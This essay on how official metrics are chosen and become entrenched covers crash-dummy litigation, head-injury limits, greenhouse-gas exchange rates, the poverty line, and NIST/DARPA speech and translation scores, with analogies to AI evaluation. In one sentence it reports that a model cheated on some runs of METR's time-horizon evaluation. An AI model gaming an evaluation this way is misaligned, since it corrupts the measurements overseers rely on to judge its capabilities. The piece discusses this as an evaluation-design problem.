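HIC is only as reproducible as the dummy that carries the instruments. In 1971 NHTSA issued a rule requiring cars to protect occupants who took no action themselves, which in practice meant fitting airbags. Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers challenged the rule in a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, which decided the case in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). The law required safety standards to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms", and the car makers succeeded mainly on objectivity.

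The judges deferred to NHTSA on the engineering. They let it require technology that manufacturers hadn't finished developing, and they let it choose between airbags and seat belts. They were much stricter about the crash-test dummy. NHTSA had taken the dummy's specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). It allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible and the chest to vary widely, and it gave no exact design for the head. Two dummies could both meet the specification and give different readings in the same crash. An SAE subcommittee had itself warned that the specification described a research tool and could serve only as a guide.

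The court set three conditions for calling a test "objective." The test must produce identical results under identical conditions, compliance must be demonstrable by a rational procedure, and the verdict must be based on instrument readings instead of people's opinions.

NHTSA answered that the dummy was the best available and promised a better specification later. It also promised not to hold a failed test against a manufacturer if the manufacturer's own properly conducted tests showed compliance and the difference came from the dummies. The judges called this assurance "illusory", because officials would have to decide for themselves what had caused the difference. They struck down the clause that prescribed the dummy, kept the rest of the rule, and told NHTSA to delay the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after it issued an adequate specification.

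Reproducibility was decisive here, in the sense given in the table, because the judges rejected the dummy even though nobody had a better one. They expressly declined to decide whether it was a poor predictor of human injury, so a perfectly uniform dummy with an unrealistic neck could have satisfied their order. Even the dummies of 1999 had a padded aluminium shell for a head, which doesn't deform as a skull does. A later appeals court, in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, said the 1972 judges had also found that the dummies failed to replicate features of the human body, but the 1972 opinion doesn't go that far.

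Judge William Miller dissented. He took "objective" to mean "measurable" and thought the limits on injury clearly qualified. He argued that testing methods develop alongside the technology they test, so requiring a finished instrument first would indefinitely postpone a device that was expected to save lives. He also pointed out that another part of the rule required the dummy to stay inside a rolling car. Anyone could check that by looking, but it would fail the majority's definition because no instrument measured it.

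### Rules and judgement

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt strict quantitative rules when powerful outsiders distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, made its cost-benefit calculations more rule-bound as railways, utilities and rival agencies attacked its projects. French state engineers, he argued, could rely on discretion because their position was secure. If he is right, a body open to challenge is likely to prefer a mechanical rule to expert judgement, even when the experts would be more accurate.

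The Chrysler case partly supports him. NHTSA faced rich opponents who could sue, and it lost the freedom to interpret doubtful test results. But the agency had tried to use its own judgement to fill gaps in its specification, rather than preferring a mechanical rule, and the car makers and judges stopped it. The case is better evidence that opponents' challenges take away officials' discretion than that officials give it up in advance.

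NHTSA's decisions in 1999 are a harder test, because the same agency faced much the same critics over three parts of the body.

NHTSA had a chest injury index that combined acceleration with how far the ribs were pushed in. In 71 tests on human surrogates, it explained injuries better than either measure alone. Car makers questioned some of the data, and some commenters feared that the stricter index would lead to more aggressive airbags. NHTSA kept separate limits for the two measures in the rule but proposed to use the combined index in its own economic analyses. This is what we would expect if the easiest metric to defend wins, but caution could also explain it. The agency wanted more data, and an error in an economic estimate does less damage than an error in a binding limit.

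Manufacturers again generally wanted separate limits for the neck, and this time NHTSA refused. It adjusted the combined index but kept it, citing the index's strong basis in biomechanics and the urgent need to protect children and adults sitting too close to an airbag. Challenging a metric evidently doesn't always lead to a simpler one.

NHTSA had to adapt the adult head injury limit for smaller people. Its calculation gave 779 for a small woman and 723 for a six-year-old child, but the agency set both at 700. It thought it unwise to let a child's limit exceed an adult's, and it noted that head size doesn't closely follow body size. Test laboratories apply these limits mechanically, but NHTSA set them partly by judgement, so Porter's argument fits how HIC is applied better than how it was designed.

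AI evaluators would find the court's three conditions hard to meet. A benchmark with a fixed script could satisfy them in principle, but a red team would struggle to because its result depends on its members' skill. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how people chose to count runs in which the model cheated, so a developer could object to it much as the car makers objected to NHTSA's assurance.

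Benchmarks might also fail in practice, because published results often omit details a regulator would need to defend a verdict. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports lacked at least one setting that another laboratory would need to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported any result. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in 51.9 percent of cases. The collection covers AI benchmarks in general, and evaluators may have recorded settings without publishing them, so these figures measure public reporting more directly than reproducibility.

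*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that AI governance needs evaluation that is both legally grounded and ongoing. The Chrysler case suggests that these aims can conflict. If a regulator changes its test whenever a new danger appears, developers have less chance to check beforehand that they will pass.

### Cost, mandate and money

Cost limited how thoroughly researchers validated HIC. Eppinger and colleagues write that a statistically adequate number of tests would have been too expensive. NHTSA instead combined evidence from volunteers, cadavers, animals, reconstructed crashes and computer simulations, and used judgement to set a tolerable level. It is less clear whether cost also determined which metric won. HIC was both the cheapest option and the most familiar, because it needs only linear acceleration, which the dummies already recorded.

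The difference in cost is larger for AI. An evaluator can rerun a benchmark in hours, while the biology trial described earlier took months. If cost decided which metric wins, public institutes would begin with automated tests and leave more expensive methods for later. The guidance from their international network, NAAIMES, is consistent with that, since it leaves red-teaming and tests of AI agents out of scope.

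A standards body's choice of metric can depend on which accidents it wants to prevent, as crash helmets show. The European standard limits HIC to 2400. The Snell Memorial Foundation, which runs a rival certification scheme, could draw on the same science of head injury, but it has no HIC limit. It tests helmets with harder blows and limits peak acceleration to 300 g. Snell and a British laboratory compared two similar models from one manufacturer, each certified to a different standard. The Snell helmets failed the European HIC limit, and the European helmets failed at Snell's impact energies. Mellor explained that the European standard is meant for softer impacts and Snell's for harder ones. He thought harder impacts deserved priority because they kill people, though softer helmets might reduce less severe injuries.

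Participants in the 2005 workshop generally agreed that crash-helmet standards should not use HIC. That agreement deserves some caution, because Snell sponsored the workshop and Snell's own standard had no HIC requirement. The FIA had put a HIC limit of 3500 into its racing-helmet standard to take account of how long an impact lasts. Mellor said no empirical evidence showed that this limit would reduce injuries or deaths.

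Industry's resources were important throughout HIC's history. Ford paid for the original tests, and employees of General Motors and Ford devised the two formulas. The American Automobile Manufacturers Association suggested the 15-millisecond interval and the limit of 700, pointing out that no specimen in the original data had suffered a fracture or brain damage with a HIC duration above 13 milliseconds. It also supplied the method for converting adult limits into limits for children. NHTSA's own computer model had produced a limit of 300 to 400 for a three-year-old, but the agency judged the two approaches roughly equivalent and adopted the industry's figure of 570, giving the association's internal consensus as one reason. The model was uncertain because researchers had very little data on children's skulls.

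Money didn't always decide the outcome. Ford went to court against a rule whose head metric descended from research Ford had funded, and the car makers lost the argument over the neck metric. The industry also sometimes asked for stricter limits. NHTSA tightened the limit on chest compression from 76 to 63 millimetres after the manufacturers' association recommended 64. The companies' advantage came largely from having done so much of the early research that most of the metrics officials could choose from had come from the industry.

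### Giving unlike injuries a common unit

Even a carefully chosen single number leaves something out. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, examines commensuration, the measurement of different things in a common unit. Commensuration makes comparison easier by turning differences of kind into differences of amount, but information that doesn't fit the unit tends to disappear from the discussion.

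The neck index that NHTSA kept is a simple example. It adds a force to a bending moment after dividing each by a reference value:

Nij = F / F_ref + M / M_ref

For an average man, the reference values are 4500 newtons of tension and 310 newton metres of forward bending. A crash that produces half of each, 2250 newtons and 155 newton metres, gives 1.0, the limit. The formula allows more bending if there is less tension. This trade-off is easy to defend because both loads can injure the same neck, and researchers can test whether the combination predicts injury.

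HIC is a less direct measure of injury. A score of 650 could come from an impact that fractures a skull or from one that injures the brain without a fracture, though a patient would hardly see these as the same kind of harm. An average over AI hazards combines even less similar harms, and it treats an insult and a bomb recipe as equally bad. Severity weights would change how much each hazard counts, but no crash test or clinical trial could show what the right weights are.

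Some people object to any exchange rate. Espeland studied a plan for a dam in Arizona that would have flooded land belonging to the Yavapai, who rejected weighing the land against money or other benefits. Assigning the land a very high value doesn't answer this objection, because the analysis still treats the land as something to trade. A person who thinks that an AI system must never help with a mass-casualty weapon could object to an average safety score for the same reason. A separate pass-or-fail rule for that hazard would address the objection better than giving the hazard more weight in the average.

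The case for a common unit is that officials have to make trade-offs anyway. If they publish the formula, critics can see how it weighs one hazard against another, which they can't do when a panel simply declares a product safe.

### What AI evaluators agree on

Evaluators need some agreement about good practice before anyone can write such a formula into a rule. One way to look for agreement is a Delphi study, in which experts separately rate a list of proposals, see a summary of the group's answers and then rate the disputed proposals again.

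Reuel and colleagues collected material that could support such a study. They screened 748 papers, kept 52 that proposed evaluation practices or reporting standards, and extracted 730 recommendations. These cover every stage of a test, from defining the construct and running a pilot to publishing the results. Two reviewers coded the recommendations independently and agreed closely. The team also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists to learn which information they considered essential. The review also contributed to a Delphi study that was still in progress when *Evaluation Cards* appeared in June 2026.

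A secondary account of a 2026 Delphi study, possibly the same one, reports consensus on 27 evaluation practices but says that laboratories, auditors, academics and regulators disagreed about piloting and about checks that a test is ready to run. If this account is accurate, the consensus is about how to test and doesn't settle which metric should be official. The groups may have disagreed because a pilot takes up the laboratory's time, while much of the benefit goes to the people who later rely on the result.

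The significance of agreement on 27 practices depends on the rules for declaring consensus. The *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), an unrelated Delphi study about research on publications, notes that 75 percent agreement is a common threshold but used 80 percent, counting only ratings of 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale as support. The mix of participants matters just as much. On a panel of 40 laboratory staff and ten regulators, a practice could reach 80 percent even if every regulator rejected it.

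## How earlier choices constrain later ones

An official body rarely chooses a metric from scratch. By the time it compares the candidates, laboratories may own the equipment for one of them, statisticians may have decades of results in it, and a law may cite it. Such early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, an effect called path dependence. It can keep a metric in use after the original reasons for choosing it no longer apply, though a metric can also last because it still serves its purpose.

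### What ties people to an old metric

Equipment and training are the most visible tie. The head injury criterion, for example, needed no new instruments. Money already spent is not in itself a reason to keep a metric, because it is gone whichever metric the body picks. But the old equipment still works, while laboratories would have to buy the new. If switching costs C and the better metric is worth an extra g a year from then on, a body that discounts the future at a yearly rate r should switch only when

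g / r > C

At a discount rate of 5 percent, a switch that costs $20 million has to bring more than $1 million a year in benefits to be worthwhile. A body with no equipment yet has to pay for one metric or the other, so it could choose between them on the basis of a much smaller advantage.

A long data series also constrains later choices, because it loses value when the method changes. The US Census Bureau considers its official poverty measure useful for tracking poverty over time because statisticians have calculated it consistently since the 1960s. The loss is smaller if earlier figures can be recalculated with the new method. An AI evaluator who kept every answer from old models can rescore them with a new metric. If the evaluator kept only the scores, they would have to test the old models again, and the developer may have withdrawn them.

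When a law or contract cites a metric, changing how the metric is measured also changes what someone owes or receives. A technical correction then becomes a dispute over money and may need a vote in a legislature.

Staff can also preserve a metric without defending it, because they judge proposals by the rules of evidence of the measurement tradition they trained in and tend to hire people with the same training. A rival metric may therefore never become a candidate. NIST had evaluated language technology for decades before it began working on AI safety, while the European Union's background was in product-safety law.

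These ties need different remedies. A grant for new equipment does nothing about a statute, and amending the statute doesn't retrain the staff.

### Do inferior standards survive?

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known argument for path dependence in 1985, using the QWERTY keyboard. In his account, its inventors arranged the letters partly to keep early typewriters' type bars from jamming. Typing schools then taught QWERTY, firms bought QWERTY machines for the typists they could hire, and new typists learned the layout that firms used. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work, but hardly anyone switched.

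The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how chance could produce such an outcome. Suppose laboratories choose one after another between two safety tests, A and B. Half prefer each test, but every laboratory also benefits from using the same one as its peers. To a laboratory that prefers A, test A is worth a + r·n_A and test B is worth b + r·n_B. Here a is greater than b, n_A and n_B are the numbers of laboratories already using each test, and r is now the value of each additional user. The laboratory abandons its favourite when

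n_B − n_A > (a − b) / r

If a − b is 6.5 and r is 1, a laboratory that prefers A switches to B once B is seven users ahead. From then on every newcomer picks B, whatever its preference, and the lead can only grow. If the other half of the laboratories prefer B just as strongly and they all arrive in random order, either test can win, and on average the outcome is settled after 49 laboratories have chosen. No laboratory in this model looks ahead, so a test that would become much better with further development can lose to one that is slightly ahead now.

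Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the keyboard story was wrong. They found serious faults in the Navy experiments, in which Dvorak may have been involved. A 1956 study for the US General Services Administration had found no case for retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis later objected more generally that a standard may survive because replacing it would cost more than the improvement is worth, or because nobody could have known about the better one when it mattered. Neither is an avoidable mistake. If a better standard is worth the cost of switching, its owner can make money by helping users switch, for instance by paying for their retraining.

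That last point is weaker for official metrics. Nobody owns a better measure of poverty, so no company can earn back the cost of getting a government to switch to it. The rest of the objection still applies, so the survival of an old metric proves very little.

Better evidence for harmful path dependence would be a neutral trial in which a rival metric did the same job better, by enough to justify switching. It would also help to know whether the people who made the original choice could have chosen the rival. If newcomers, who have no old equipment, records or legal duties tied to the old metric, choose the new one while everyone else keeps the old one, those ties probably explain the difference. If newcomers also choose the old metric, it may suit their needs, or they may want to compare their results with everyone else's.

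### An exchange rate for greenhouse gases

Greenhouse gases differ in how strongly they warm the planet and in how long they stay in the air. A government that wants one target for all of them needs an exchange rate, and since the 1990s the official one has been the 100-year global warming potential (GWP). It compares a kilogram of a gas with a kilogram of carbon dioxide:

GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ F_gas(t) dt / ∫₀ᴴ F_CO₂(t) dt

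F is the gas's radiative forcing, its effect on the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it emits. H is the time horizon, the number of years over which that effect adds up.

In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, presented the index over three time horizons without singling out 100 years. Its *Policymakers Summary* gave methane a value of 63 over 20 years, 21 over 100 and 9 over 500, and called the figures preliminary. It recommended a longer horizon for cumulative effects and a shorter one for the near-term response to a change in emissions. But its worked example, which compared human emissions of different gases in 1990, used only 100 years. On that horizon, the year's 300 million tonnes of methane had about 24 percent as much effect as its 26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The same calculation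 gives 73 percent over 20 years and 10 percent over 500.

Methane's value falls as the time horizon lengthens because the gas stays in the atmosphere for only about ten years on average. If it decays at a steady rate, about 14 percent of a release is left after 20 years and almost none after 100. Most of its effect therefore occurs within the first 20 years, while carbon dioxide's effect keeps accumulating for centuries.

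Two years later the IPCC wrote that no single horizon was ideal for every use. It also withdrew support for its 1990 estimates of indirect effects, such as those from methane reacting with other gases, because the estimates were too uncertain. Negotiators preparing for the new climate treaty still wanted a number. In December 1993 the treaty's interim secretariat sent them the United Nations' *Methodologies to calculate the contributions of different gases to climate change* (1993). This note said that scientists still considered the work preliminary but that policymakers would "soon need agreed reference values that are simple to use". Its main table gave only 100-year values. Two pages later the note asked the negotiators which horizon would be most appropriate, and suggested 20, 50, 100 or 500 years.

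In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, governments chose to compare greenhouse gases by their warming effect over 100 years. The protocol used the values from the IPCC's second assessment, which counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is a Global Warming Potential?*, the protocol fixed these values so that later science wouldn't change targets that countries had already accepted. The IPCC has published new values four times since then. Kyoto's second period used the fourth assessment's values, and the rules of the Paris Agreement require those from the fifth assessment or a later one that the parties agree on. Governments have updated the values but kept the 100-year horizon.

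### What a tonne of methane is worth

The fifth assessment, whose scientific volume appeared in 2013, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane a year, and then halves its methane emissions.

| Measure | One tonne of methane counts as | The country's total falls by |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year GWP | 84 tonnes of CO₂ | 31% |
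| 100-year GWP | 28 tonnes of CO₂ | 18% |
| 100-year global temperature potential | 4 tonnes of CO₂ | 4% |

Global temperature potential, which Keith Shine and colleagues proposed in 2005, compares gases by how much warmer they make the planet in one chosen year. A century after methane is released, almost all of it has gone and only a little of the warming it caused remains. Global warming potential (GWP) still includes the warming effect from the early decades, so its figure for methane is seven times as large.

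The newer metric has the advantage of measuring temperature, which is closer than radiative forcing to what people care about. But calculating temperature requires further assumptions about how the climate responds, and the IPCC pointed out in 1990 that forcing is much easier to calculate with confidence. Users also have to pick a year. In slides for the climate treaty's secretariat (UNFCCC 2014), Shine listed the choices behind any such metric, including which effect to measure, whether to consider a single release or continuing emissions, and whether to total the effect over time or measure it at one date. Experts who reject GWP can disagree on every one of these. IPCC (2007) explained that GWP's simplifications are hard to judge objectively without agreement on which impacts to count and how to weigh them over time, and both involve value judgements.

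Countries' interests also differ. A country with many cattle would report much lower emissions if a ton of methane counted as 4 tons of carbon dioxide instead of 28, and much higher emissions if it counted as 84.

The case for keeping the 100-year measure rests partly on the drawbacks of the alternatives. Climate Analytics (2017), a climate policy institute, argued that moving to a 20-year measure would draw effort away from carbon dioxide, causing more long-term warming, more acidic oceans and more damage for future generations. The 100-year temperature measure, another alternative, gives governments little reason to deal with methane soon.

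The strongest criticism is that no single exchange rate can describe both a steady source and a new one. A cattle herd that has stayed the same size for decades emits methane about as fast as its earlier emissions break down, so it adds little further warming, while a new herd raises the concentration quickly. The *Consensus Article Calling for Separate Indication of Short and Long-Lived Greenhouse Gases* quotes estimates that the 100-year GWP overstates the temperature effect of constant methane emissions by a factor of three to four, but understates the effect of a new source by a factor of four to five over its first 20 years. It recommends that governments state separate figures for short-lived and long-lived gases in their targets. The 1993 note had already mentioned a proposal that countries base any use of GWP on a detailed inventory of each gas.

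This case gives some support to Liebowitz and Margolis. The negotiators could have chosen other time horizons, and nobody has shown that one rival is better for every purpose. Standard methods for calculating products' carbon footprints have also adopted the 100-year measure, although their users may only want figures that match everyone else's. But the early choice probably shifted the burden of proof. In 1993 all the horizons were open to discussion, whereas supporters of a new one would now have to persuade nearly 200 countries that have already set targets in the old unit. The Paris rules let countries report other metrics, including global temperature potential, but only as supplementary information.

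### A poverty line based on food

In the early 1960s, Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the US Social Security Administration, based her poverty thresholds on the cheapest of the Department of Agriculture's food plans. A 1955 survey had found that families spent about a third of their after-tax income on food, so for families of three or more she multiplied the plan's cost by three. The Johnson administration adopted her thresholds in 1965 for its War on Poverty, and the Bureau of the Budget made them the basis of the official statistics in 1969. The Institute for Research on Poverty's *Who Experiences Poverty?* notes that the formula has since changed mainly to keep up with inflation.

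The multiple of three still reflects the spending habits of the 1950s. If food took an eighth of family budgets today, Orshansky's method would give a multiple of eight.

The official poverty measure also counts only cash income before tax. In 2025 a family of two adults and two children was poor if it had less than $32,649. If such a family earned $30,000 and received $6,000 in food assistance, it would count as poor with or without the assistance, so the official rate can't show whether the programme works. The National Academies' *Final Comments* summarises a workshop on common metrics at which the survey researcher Norman Bradburn called a measure bad if it doesn't respond to the policy meant to change it. He gave the poverty measure as his example.

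A National Academies panel proposed a replacement for the old poverty measure in 1995. It recommended thresholds based on what families spend on food, clothing, shelter and a little more, adjusted for local housing costs. It also wanted to add benefits such as food assistance to a family's income and subtract taxes, medical costs and work expenses. The government took 15 years to act on the proposal, and then did so only partly. According to Creamer, who works on poverty statistics at the Census Bureau, an interagency group asked for a new measure in 2010. The bureau has published the resulting Supplemental Poverty Measure alongside the old measure since 2011.

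In September 2026, Chatlani (2026) reported in *Census data* that the official poverty rate for 2025 had fallen by half a percentage point to 10.2 percent, the lowest on record, while the supplemental rate was essentially unchanged at 13.1 percent. The supplemental rate is higher, even though it counts more kinds of help as income, because it also subtracts expenses and generally uses higher thresholds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Research Supplemental Poverty Measure (in dollars), 2024-2025* (2026) puts the 2025 threshold at $41,701 for renters and $34,326 for owners without a mortgage.

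### Why the old line still decides who gets help

Federal programmes such as Medicaid use the poverty guidelines, a simplified version of the official thresholds, to decide who qualifies. A 1981 law requires the government to update the guidelines every year for inflation. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Annual Update of the HHS Poverty Guidelines* (2026) states that they don't come from the supplemental measure.

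A new poverty line would cost money because benefit programmes use the line to set income limits. The 2026 guideline for a family of four in most states is $33,000, so a programme that accepts families up to 185 percent of the guideline has a limit of $61,050. Using the supplemental threshold for renters instead would raise that limit to about $77,000. If the government used a lower threshold for owners without a mortgage, one family could qualify while another with the same income did not. The economist Robert Pollak predicted at the workshop that strong constituencies would resist a new definition because it would change eligibility for benefits. Bradburn added that the official measure belonged to the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's office, where it was more likely to become political than at a statistical agency.

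Leaving benefit eligibility alone is also defensible. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls the supplemental poverty measure a work in progress, and in July 2026 it corrected errors in the thresholds for 2019 to 2024. The Census Bureau's *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) reports that the corrections lowered the rates for 2019 to 2023 by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. A change of 0.3 points reclassifies about a million people. Researchers can replace their old figures, but a benefits office can't easily redo its eligibility decisions from five years ago.

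Complexity is a weaker defence of the present system. Officials would find it hard to calculate every applicant's taxes and medical costs, as the supplemental measure requires, but the guidelines supply only a threshold, and each programme already defines income for itself. Congress could change the threshold without adopting the rest of the supplemental measure. The present system is also inconsistent about Alaska and Hawaii. They have their own guidelines because the Office of Economic Opportunity, which no longer exists, began that practice between 1966 and 1970, but the Census Bureau's thresholds have never included separate figures for them.

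This case offers better evidence of path dependence than the climate one, because groups that relied on the old poverty line to different degrees behaved differently. Statisticians and researchers, who lose little by adding a second measure, took up the new one. Programmes with legal rules and budgets built on the old line kept it. The long data series seems to have mattered less, since Christopher Wimer and colleagues at Columbia University have estimated a version of the supplemental measure back to 1967. This split doesn't prove that the old line is worse for deciding eligibility, which needs more stability than research does.

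### Countries that fit the procedure

Earlier choices also affect who has a say in later ones. A country's system for writing its own standards, which may be a century old, can help or hinder that country in international committees on much newer subjects.

In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli tested their 2003 argument that influence over international standards depends on getting information early and presenting a single national position. The study covers the International Accounting Standards Board, ISO and IEC. ISO and IEC together account for 85 percent of all international product standards. The study draws on surveys of businesses in several countries and industries, and its results support the argument.

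Büthe and Mattli (2011) find in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* that American institutions fit the international body well in financial reporting but poorly in product standards, while the reverse is true of European institutions. American interests tend to prevail in finance and European interests in products. A country's overall economic power does not seem to explain this pattern, since it should bring about equal success in both fields.

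The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of institutional fit, because the two fields differ in other ways. For instance, the size of American capital markets may give the United States power over accounting rules that it lacks over machine parts. The surveys also rely on businesses' accounts of their own experience. A single national voice may mainly represent industry, since Büthe (2010), in *Standards for Global Markets*, finds that non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented in standards organisations.

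The theory implies that the choice of forum matters even before anyone proposes an AI safety metric. If ISO and IEC treat a safety test as another product standard, European bodies should have an advantage. That advantage would be much smaller in a network of government institutes with no national ballots and few industry delegates.

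## How NIST and DARPA made official metrics for language technology

AI evaluators' reliance on fixed test sets and automatic scores comes from speech recognition and machine translation. In those fields, a research funder chose the official metrics without a standards committee. The funder was the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which wanted proof that the military research it paid for was making progress. From the 1980s, it had NIST measure the results.

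### A field that lost its funders' trust

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee, ALPAC, to review computer translation and related research. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of a general scientific text without human help and that "none is in immediate prospect". Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. According to *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, people mainly remember the report as a negative verdict on the field's quality, progress and economic value.

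Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, thinks an appendix to the report, an evaluation study by the psychologist John Carroll, had as great an impact as the report itself. Carroll asked readers how intelligible each translation was, and then how much the original added to what they had learned from the translation. Later evaluators asked much the same questions.

In 1969 the committee's chairman, John Pierce, attacked speech recognition too, saying it attracted money through glamour and deceit. DARPA funded some speech research until the mid-1970s, then stopped for about ten years.

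### One test for every team

DARPA resumed funding language technology in 1986, when its programme manager Charles Wayne proposed that every team work on the same task and let a neutral party score the results. The linguist Mark Liberman argues that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time.

Organisers collected recordings and had people transcribe them. NIST kept some of this material back and gave the teams the rest to build their systems. For the test, it sent out recordings that were new to the teams, without transcripts, and the teams returned their systems' output by a deadline. NIST then scored all the output with the same program. Its 1998 test on broadcast news used three hours of recordings and scored systems under two conditions. One set no limit on computing time, and the other required processing to take less than ten times the length of the recording.

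DARPA benefited mainly by being able to compare teams. If each laboratory had tested itself on its own recordings, a low error rate might only have meant that the speech was easy. The agency could also follow progress from year to year and use the results to decide whether to continue, redirect or end a project. IARPA's *Babel Overview* (2011), a briefing from the US intelligence agencies' research arm, reproduces NIST's chart of error rates since 1988. The tests range from people reading aloud to broadcast news and telephone conversations, and the chart marks human transcribers' error rate of 2 to 4 percent for comparison. Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* reports that machines still got 25 to 30 percent of words wrong in NIST's tests on telephone conversations, and gives such limitations as the reason for new DARPA work.

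Researchers disliked being tested twice a year, but they were soon scoring their own systems every hour. Some groups took part without DARPA funding. The speech scientist Hervé Bourlard and colleagues warned in 1996 that the pressure to lower error rates discouraged new ideas, since most new methods do worse at first.

### Word error rate

The official metric for speech recognition was word error rate:

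WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference transcript

Software lines up the system's output with a human transcript and counts the changes needed to turn one into the other. Suppose a doctor says, "Take two tablets before meals and do not drink alcohol", which is ten words.

| System's transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| take two tablets before meals and do not drink **any** alcohol | 1 insertion | 10% |
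| take two tablets before meals and do drink alcohol | 1 deletion ("not") | 10% |
| take **ten** tablets before meals and do not drink alcohol | 1 substitution | 10% |
| **uh** take **ten** tablets before meals and do drink alcohol | 1 of each | 30% |

All three transcripts have an error rate of 10 percent, even though the extra "any" is harmless, losing "not" reverses a warning, and "ten tablets" could poison someone. Writing "don't" for "do not" would otherwise count as a 20 percent error rate, so NIST's scoring rules treated such variants as equal.

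Word error rate suited DARPA anyway, because the agency wanted to compare transcription systems in general, and people seldom disagree much about which words a speaker said. Once the transcript and rules exist, scoring requires no judgment, so the metric would probably have satisfied the court that rejected NHTSA's crash-test dummy. A hospital buying dictation software would need a different metric, or at least an additional one for errors that change a treatment.

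### From human ratings to BLEU

Scoring a translation is harder because a sentence can have many good translations. DARPA's evaluations in the early 1990s therefore relied on people to rate adequacy (how much of the original's meaning the translation conveyed) and fluency (how well it read). A later version used scales from 1 to 5, on which a perfect English sentence about the wrong subject could score 5 for fluency and 1 for adequacy.

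Such ratings can take months, and people have to repeat the work whenever a system changes. In July 2001 IBM researchers presented DARPA's contractors with an automatic substitute called BLEU. It compares the output with a human reference translation by counting shared n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in the reference, counting each n-gram at most as many times as it appears in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, stops a system from scoring well by translating only the easy words. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is e^(1 − r/c) when the output is shorter and 1 otherwise.

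Suppose the reference is "the committee will publish its report on Monday morning" and the system writes "the committee will publish the report on Monday". Seven of its eight words match, because the second "the" has no partner in the reference. So do five of its seven two-word sequences, three of its six three-word sequences and one of its five four-word sequences:

(7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = (1/16)^(1/4) = 0.5

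The output is one word shorter than the reference, so BP is e^(1 − 9/8), or 0.88, and BLEU is 0.44. Evaluators normally pool the counts over a whole test set, often with several references for each sentence.

If the system had written "the committee will publish no report on Monday", every count would be the same and BLEU would still be 0.44. Like word error rate, BLEU doesn't distinguish a harmless error from one that reverses the meaning.

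BLEU's lead inventor called it "cheap, fast, and good" (Papineni 2002). The first two claims were hard to dispute. To support the third, the IBM team reported that BLEU scores correlated at 0.99 with ratings by people who read only English and at 0.96 with ratings by bilinguals. But those figures came from only five sets of translations, three by machines and two by people. A high correlation is easy to get from five points when some are far apart, and it doesn't show that a metric can separate two similar systems.

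DARPA commissioned NIST to build a scoring tool based on IBM's work, and by 2002 the tool was the main measure for translation in TIDES, DARPA's language programme at the time. DARPA already had human ratings, so it seems to have wanted the tool for its speed and lower cost. The correlation between the tool's scores and human ratings gave the agency a reason to think it wasn't losing much validity.

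### The case against BLEU

In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn published the best-known critique of BLEU. They pointed out that a system can rearrange the matching pieces of a sentence without lowering its score. In the example above, the nonsensical "report on Monday no the committee will publish" also scores 0.44. They concluded that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

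Callison-Burch and his co-authors also found that in NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry people rated best came sixth on BLEU. With that entry included, BLEU accounted for 14 percent of the variation in adequacy ratings. The entry was unusual because people who hadn't seen the Arabic had edited the machine's output, and the correlation was strong without it. But in another comparison, BLEU also underrated a system built on handwritten rules relative to statistical systems, which learn their word sequences from human translations. The researchers therefore recommended using BLEU to track changes to one system or compare similar ones, but not to rank systems of different kinds.

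DARPA had already chosen a different official measure, human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), for its next language programme, GALE, which started in 2005. An editor makes the fewest changes needed for the output to be fluent and mean the same as the reference. HTER is the number of edits divided by the number of reference words, where moving a whole phrase counts as one edit. For "the committee will publish the report on Monday", the editor only has to add "morning", so the score is 1/9, or 11 percent. For the version with "no report", the editor also has to replace "no", so the score is 22 percent. HTER therefore penalises the reversed meaning, but no more than any other one-word mistake.

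Matthew Snover and colleagues found in 2006 that HTER correlated better with human judgements than BLEU did, but it required a person to edit each machine translation, which took roughly three to seven minutes per sentence. DARPA still used HTER for a programme in which teams had to reach set targets to continue. The teams kept using BLEU and other automatic scores in their daily work.

| Evaluation | Official measure |
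|---|---|
| DARPA and NIST speech tests, from the late 1980s | Word error rate |
| DARPA translation tests, early 1990s | Human ratings, including adequacy and fluency |
| TIDES translation tests, from 2002 | BLEU and a NIST variant of it |
| GALE translation tests, from 2005 | HTER |

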